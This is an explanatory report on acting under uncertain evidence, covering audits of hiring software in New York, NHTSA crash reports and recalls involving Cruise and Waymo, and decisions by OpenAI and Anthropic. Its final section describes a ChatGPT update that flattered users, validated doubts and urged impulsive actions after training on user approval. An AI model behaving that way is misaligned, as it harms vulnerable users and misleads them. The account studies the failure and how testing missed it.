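Two invented employers show why the number of applicants matters. The table applies both the four-fifths rule and the two-proportion test to their results.

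| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 40 of 100 | 4,000 of 10,000 |
| Women selected | 30 of 100 | 3,400 of 10,000 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.51 to 1.10 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| z | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| Below four-fifths? | Yes | No |
| Statistically significant? | No | Yes |

At the small employer, the gap is ten percentage points and the standard error is 6.7 points. If the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.80, enough to satisfy the rule.

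At the large employer, the gap is only six points, but the standard error is 0.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The tool selected 600 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. An official who looked only at the four-fifths rule would have no reason to investigate the gap.

Neither the 0.8 threshold nor a test of statistical significance is reliable enough to use alone. If a tool selected men and women with the same 40% probability, about one in five audits of 100 men and 100 women would still show a ratio below 0.8. A full audit under Local Law 144 can contain 23 groups (two sexes, seven race and ethnicity categories and their 14 combinations), which makes a low ratio even more likely to appear by chance. But with only 100 men and 100 women, an official who waited for statistical significance would usually miss even a ten-percentage-point disparity.

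The confidence intervals are more useful. The small employer's data are compatible with anything from a severe disparity to a slight advantage for women, so it should collect more data and meanwhile check that the tool measures something the job requires. The large employer already knows the disparity is real and roughly how big it is, so more data would add little, and it should instead find out what in the tool causes the gap. Local Law 144 requires the ratio but not the interval.

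### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' earlier sample, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but the sample covered 13 reports with about 30 ratios each, so as many as nine of the 13 reports could have contained a low ratio.

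The ratios are often unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not give their sex. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 30% and the ratio to 0.75. If they were all women whom it selected, the women's rate would be higher than the men's.

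Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for audits that some employers present as proof of fairness.

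Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. A job seeker who reads one employer's audit often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores don't measure how the tool treats people.

Even good data can give a misleading ratio for tools that produce scores. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who make up 8% of the men and 4% of the women, then women are interviewed at half the rate of men, a ratio of 0.5.

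Some of these faults come from the auditors and some from the city's rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers were a random sample from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

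The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted its audit where the students did not look. It may also have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because they cannot tell which employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

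Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The answer depends on how much weight they give to the software's score, and nobody outside the company can see that weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some or all of them may be right. One of the others said it used such hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City.

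The published audits also probably show better results than the ones employers keep private. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. This evidence is anecdotal, but employers have a clear reason to withhold bad results. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing.

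### The city's enforcement

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations and received only two about hiring tools in the law's first two years, according to Hoodline (2026). The department told state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But applicants rejected by a program rarely know that it exists, let alone that the employer should have had it audited.

People who did try to complain could easily fail. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the hotline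 told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, performs audits under Local Law 144.)

DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers posted the results. DCWP had hardly used its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts.

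All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so even a perfect review could not have found an employer that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix the complaints process, monitor whether employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. But it cited limited resources in declining to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

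### Should a low ratio require action?

Defenders of the law can point to some benefits. An employer that commissions an audit has to measure its results and think about how it uses the tool. Wright and colleagues, who are among the law's main critics, think this is the most likely way for the law to change the industry. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the audit as a minimum set of tests and hope that other cities and states will write similar laws that fix the New York law's limitations. Their company, Eticas.ai, has built software to help employers comply, so it has a commercial interest in such laws.

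There are also good reasons not to ban every tool with a ratio below 0.8. A low ratio can easily be due to chance, as the small employer's results show. A real disparity can come from a legitimate job requirement. A ban would also give employers another reason to claim that the law does not cover them or to hide bad audits.

Wright and colleagues would still prefer a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. They also want the law to cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and to require a public repository for all audits. These two changes seem more urgent than the minimum ratio, which would have little effect while employers can choose whether to publish an audit. An employer with a low ratio currently risks a lawsuit if it publishes the audit and probably risks little if it does not.

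The critics also want employers to publish figures for the human process that would replace the tool. A job seeker who sees a ratio of 0.7 may want a human to review the application instead, but human reviewers may produce a lower ratio. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers as well as its model for bias, and found it in both. Local Law 144 does not require employers to make that comparison.

A milder rule could require the employer to explain a low or statistically significant ratio in writing, and to repeat the audit with more data if the sample was small. The city would then have a requirement to enforce when an audit revealed a problem, without banning a tool because of two applicants.

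### Changes in 2026

Local Law 144 relied partly on federal enforcement, because a bad audit could in theory lead to an EEOC investigation. This threat became much weaker after April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office argued that the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" and that disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In its view, employers would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

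In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. She argues that disparate-impact law applies the right test to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Her argument is especially persuasive for software, because a program can exclude a group because of patterns in its training data without anyone intending it.

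The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The agenda is only a statement of intent, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out, so the guidelines stand until the EEOC issues a final rule. Even then, applicants could still sue under Title VII. Courts could also keep using the four-fifths rule as a rough guide, though it would carry less authority.

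Rescinding the guidelines would not change the audits, because Local Law 144 does not mention the four-fifths rule. Another federal proposal could affect them more directly. The city's rules take their race and sex categories from the EEO-1 report, a yearly count of staff that large employers send to the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that report, after a 2–1 vote that the law firm Seyfarth describes as the start of the process. If the commission goes ahead, the city may have to write the categories into its own rules.

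New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. Hoodline reports that a May 2026 bill would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI and refer cases to other agencies.

DCWP also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, says the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The department could use these resources to question employers that say the law does not cover them. Before Levine took over, it told the Comptroller that it would not look for such employers without a complaint.

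## Crash reports and recalls of automated vehicles in the United States

New York's enforcement agency has mostly waited for complaints about hiring software, and Local Law 144 does not let it require an employer to fix a tool because of a low impact ratio. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, has much stronger powers. It can require companies to report crashes, open an investigation because of one news story, and order a recall.

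The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and no federal standard yet measures how well software drives. The regulatory agenda that OMB publishes includes a planned rule that should eventually lead to repeatable tests of driving behaviour, but the first step is only to ask for comments on how to assess that behaviour. Most of the public evidence about automated vehicles comes from the roads where they already drive.

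### What companies must report

Since June 2021, a Standing General Order from NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators, currently 106, to report certain crashes. The version now in force, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. "Level 2" driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to keep watching the road. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

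| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
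| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if it has heard only an unverified allegation in a lawsuit or a news story. But companies do not have to search for crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes that Ford learned about late, one from a social media post two weeks afterwards and the other from federal investigators after a month. The group wants manufacturers that can monitor their vehicles remotely to be required to find such crashes.

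NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for. These are some of the most useful details for working out what went wrong. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

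Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring companies to report Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow, or to send routine updates when they had nothing new to report. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the amended order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026).

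The order covers only crashes, which probably matters more than the longer deadline. If a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, its operator does not have to report it. Some commenters wanted the order to cover near misses, but NHTSA thought this would burden companies too much.

### When a fault requires a recall

Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA and provide a free remedy when it finds a safety-related defect. The law defines safety as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them, but sets no number of crashes that makes a risk unreasonable. In 1975, in a case about General Motors truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court required a "significant number of failures", which it defined as any number that was not trivial. What counts as trivial depends on how often comparable parts fail and how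 important the part is to safety, so steering failures can justify a recall after far fewer cases than radio failures.

NHTSA's defects office screens complaints, crash reports and news stories. If it sees a possible problem, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for data. It can then move to an engineering analysis, a more detailed study that sometimes includes testing. If it concludes there is a defect, it asks for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order one after giving the company and the public a chance to respond. Companies usually recall their vehicles before NHTSA orders them to. For driving software, a recall normally means an update, and the cars may stay on the road throughout.

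NHTSA has opened investigations of driverless taxis after crashes that did very little harm. In January 2026 a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026) examines whether the car should have been more cautious around a school at drop-off time. Avride, a smaller operator, had 16 crashes and one minor injury before NHTSA began investigating it in May 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August.

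Recalls can also follow incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as the collisions of Waymo cars with gates and chains covered in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) begins with one unoccupied Waymo car at a flooded stretch of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a third Waymo recall, over driving at speed in freeway construction zones, and its chronology begins with meetings of the company's safety committee.

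The agency therefore needs little evidence to ask a company questions, but it needs more as it moves towards an order that the company could challenge in court.

### Why NHTSA does not wait for deaths

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a driverless fleet is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American driving in general. If a fleet's death rate is r per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below 1.09, it has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

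n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025). A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one in three chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one death. If it were 20% safer, it would need more than ten billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

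Automated driving software would change before a fleet had driven enough miles to measure its death rate. Waymo's school bus recall covered versions released from 20 August 2025 until an update on 5 November. The fleet drove about 22 million miles in those 11 weeks. Ordinary traffic would average about 0.25 deaths over that distance, so NHTSA could not have learned from deaths whether those versions were safe.

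Traffic violations and near misses happen more often than injuries, so they can reveal a fault sooner. If one in 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus hit a child, a regulator that waited for an injury would typically act only after hundreds of violations. But nobody knows the real ratio of violations to injuries, and it must vary a great deal. A regulator that treated every violation alike could push companies to spend their time on harmless ones.

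In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

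### Crash counts without mileage

The crash reports are public, but the Standing General Order does not require companies to say how far their vehicles drove. Without the mileage, a reader can mistake the company with more crashes for the more dangerous one. Suppose one company's vehicles had 60 crashes in 60 million miles and another's had 12 in three million miles. The second company's crash rate would be four times as high, even though it had one-fifth as many crashes.

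Even with mileage data, companies' crash counts would not be fully comparable. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Comparisons between Level 2 systems are especially unreliable, since most of those cars belong to private owners and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash.

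In May 2026 NHTSA refused to add mileage to the crash reports. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not a way to produce scorecards, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable if the aim is to find defects, because a detailed account of one crash can reveal a fault without a crash rate. But it leaves outsiders dependent on what each company chooses to publish. When NHTSA began investigating Avride, the company replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, a claim nobody could check from the crash reports. Operators of driverless fleets already know their mileage, so reporting it monthly would take very little work.

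### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

Companies also write the reports themselves and can leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

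Cruise employees knew about the dragging when the company met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the employees had planned to show the video without explaining it. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and the employees did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left it out.

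California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown officials the whole video. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

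In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update how they responded after a collision. It estimated that without the update a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise thus accepted that one such crash was enough to require a recall, even for a fault this rare.

In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies and passenger services in driverless cars, fined Cruise $112,500. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The prosecutors deferred prosecution on condition that Cruise cooperate and improve its compliance.

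These fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis. A regulator that issues permits can suspend a service first and leave the company to show that its cars are safe. NHTSA, by contrast, would normally have had to establish a defect before forcing a recall.

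The episode also weakens NHTSA's case against independent checks of crash reports. The agency argued in May 2026 that such checks would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police records, news stories and complaints. Officials learned of the dragging within days, but partly because there was a video and several agencies were asking about the crash. A less prominent crash might not have been filmed or drawn questions from several agencies.

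### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 a news report showed a Waymo car in Atlanta slowing for such a bus and then driving around it while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. There had been no crash or injury, but the agency reasoned that Waymo's fleet, which was driving two million miles a week, had very likely done the same thing before.

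The Austin school district in Texas then checked video from its bus cameras. Its drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the video showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August. By late November the district had found 19. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

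Waymo had also noticed the problem. Its recall report describes an incident, identified through the company's monitoring, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). On 5 November, Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD (2025) replied by letter that five of the 19 violations had happened since then, and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school.

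Five violations are enough to draw a conclusion about the updates. The first 14 occurred over about 11 weeks, or 1.3 a week. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, mentions all 19 violations, so the last five occurred within the 19 days after the assurance of 5 November. If the updates had prevented nine tenths of violations, the expected number in that period would have been about a third of a violation, and the chance of five or more would have been roughly one in 30,000. However, Waymo told NHTSA that it did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the five cars may have been running the old software. In that case the assurance was premature, but the fix might still have worked.

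Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours or planned to. The company declined the district's request. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, told WSMV, "They did not agree with our risk assessment" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a formal list of questions, and a week later Waymo filed a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles. The cars, which already had the update the recall required, stayed on the road.

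The violations continued. The NTSB, a federal board that investigates transport accidents but cannot order recalls, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The second involved a bus on a special-needs route. The Austin school district again asked Waymo to stop operating during school hours. By then, Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of the nine happened before 20 August 2025, the software versions named in the recall cannot have caused it, and the fault may be older or broader than Waymo reported.

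On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company finished installing the fix, but it has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Press reports do not provide it either. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, still gave 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, fewer than the districts had counted by January.

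NHTSA's statement shows that violations continued after the fix, but they may have become less frequent. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. In a hypothetical case, 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before the fix and 30 in the roughly 37 school weeks after it would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about half, even though most of the incidents came after the fix. Waymo's cars may also have driven more miles in the later period. NHTSA could settle the question by publishing the number of incidents and the miles driven in each period.

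Waymo says it has had no citations over school buses since March. This is encouraging, but citations can undercount violations, because someone has to notice each violation and decide to issue a citation. Footage from the bus cameras that recorded the original cases would be better evidence. As of early December, NHTSA had not announced a conclusion.

### How automated and human crash rates compare

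According to Waymo's own figures, reported in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer accidents involving pedestrians. The school bus violations do not mean that the cars are less safe than human drivers overall.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. They calculated Waymo's rate by dividing the crashes it reported under the Standing General Order by its mileage. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusting for where in each city Waymo's cars drove. They also added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures, because police never hear about many minor crashes.

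A comparison based on insurance claims avoids some of the problems with police data. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. If 26 is right, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's expected number of claims runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, so even at the upper end the reduction would be about 70%. Injury claims are common enough to show a large difference with less than a tenth of the mileage that the calculation for deaths requires.

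The two studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the roads studied. They are weaker evidence about deaths, bad weather, freeways (which the early studies left out) or other companies' cars. The average human driver is a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving cars with old brakes. Waymo employees worked on both studies, though outsiders can check the crash reports.

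### The argument that delay costs lives

Operators often argue that every delay in deployment leaves more driving to humans, who kill about 40,000 people a year on American roads. Cruise ran newspaper advertisements in 2023 that said "Humans are terrible drivers". Kalra and Groves (2017) made this argument more carefully in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*. They compared scenarios where regulators allowed automated cars once they were slightly safer than people or waited for nearly perfect ones, and found that waiting usually led to more deaths.

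The argument against delaying automated cars is strong on a large scale. If they did a tenth of American driving, about 330 billion miles a year, and prevented four fifths of the deaths that driving would otherwise cause, each year of delay would lead to nearly 2,900 more deaths. Banning such cars because of a few frightening crashes would be a serious mistake.

It is a much less persuasive reason to refuse Austin's request. At two million miles a week, Waymo's whole fleet was replacing driving that would have led to about one death every 46 weeks. If Austin accounted for a tenth of those miles, and school travel times for a fifth of Austin's, a pause during those hours would have had to last about 44 years to result in one additional death, even if Waymo's cars prevented every death. A pause might also have led to some extra injuries, which are far more common than deaths, but the cars would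 still have been available for most of the day.

Waymo could also have kept driving during those hours with a human safety driver in each car, and counted how often the driver had to step in. Safety drivers do not catch everything, and all 16 of Avride's crashes happened with one in the seat, but stopping for a school bus is easy to supervise. The district was recording 1.5 violations a week, so by the same formula as for deaths, two weeks without an intervention would have shown with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by 90% would have taken about 20 school weeks without an intervention, at the cost of the drivers' wages.

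## Two AI developers' decisions on uncertain test results

In spring 2025, two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had to act on uncertain test results under rules they had written themselves, whereas Waymo answers to a regulator that can demand its data and order a recall. OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, even though some testers thought it felt slightly off, and withdrew it within days. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them.

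### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". This could harm people who turn to a chatbot for advice when they are ill or upset.

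The fault probably came from training. In one stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

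OpenAI used four kinds of test before the release:

| Test | What it could detect | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Weaknesses in maths, coding, chat and general usefulness | They were not broad or deep enough, and none tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Dangerous help for malicious users, and bad answers about topics such as suicide | They mostly covered deliberate misuse |
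| A trial with a small number of users | Whether users liked the new version and how they used it | Users can like flattery |
| Conversations with expert testers | Anything that seemed wrong to an experienced person | Some testers felt that the behaviour was off, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy |

The user trial could not have caught the fault, however many users it included, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by measuring users' approval. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version, but not whether it was good for them. The trial also favoured first impressions. In its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

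### The expert testers' warning

OpenAI considered whether a few testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers were mostly worried about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI has not published how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the good ones. With these invented figures, they would feel uneasy about 35 of every 100 updates, of which only eight would be faulty.

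A one-in-four chance that testers' concerns are right is a good reason to delay an update for a week and find out what is bothering them, though a poor reason to abandon it. Waiting would have done little harm, since users would have kept a version that already worked. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user describes a bad plan or an unfounded suspicion, and compared how often the old and new versions agreed.

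Monitoring worked much better than the tests. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had the earlier version and ran the model on its own computers.

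OpenAI then changed its release conditions so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (made-up answers) can block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a qualitative impression and the user trial looks good. It had previously used its deception and hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

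These changes are sensible, but they don't specify how strong a tester's impression has to be. A numerical threshold for a feeling would make little sense. OpenAI could instead require whoever approves a release over a tester's objection to explain the decision in writing. It could then check how often the objections were right and learn within a year or two how much weight to give them.

The second explanation was also better public reporting. The software developer Simon Willison had found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a computer outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

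### Anthropic's threshold for weapons

Anthropic was worried about a much rarer and more serious kind of harm. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, requires stronger protections for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the company's first use of a stricter level, ASL-3. A model reached the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

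Anthropic could not test this directly by asking people to build a weapon, so it used substitutes. According to the *System card*, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the Claude 4 models, these included virology problems, trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tests than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some outside testers also reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time, had improved less, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary level, ASL-2.

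The results did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic released it with classifiers, additional AI models that read prompts and responses in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers, and tightened security to stop anyone stealing the model. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

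### What "cannot rule out" requires

The policy required stricter protections if a model had reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This put the burden of proof on the developer. The protections applied to Opus 4 until Anthropic could show that it was safely below the threshold, even if nobody had shown that the model could help someone build a weapon.

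Anthropic's rule also removes a reason to test badly. A tax agency that has to act only if a disparity is proven can avoid acting by running a small trial, which will probably miss the disparity. Under Anthropic's rule, a small trial doesn't settle the question, so the safeguards stay, and a developer that wants to remove them has to run a better test.

"Sufficiently far below" is still a judgement, because no test can rule out every way a model might help. A company could read the phrase so strictly that it would put every model under ASL-3, or so loosely that it could exempt almost any model. Anthropic did neither in spring 2025, since it treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently based on their test results.

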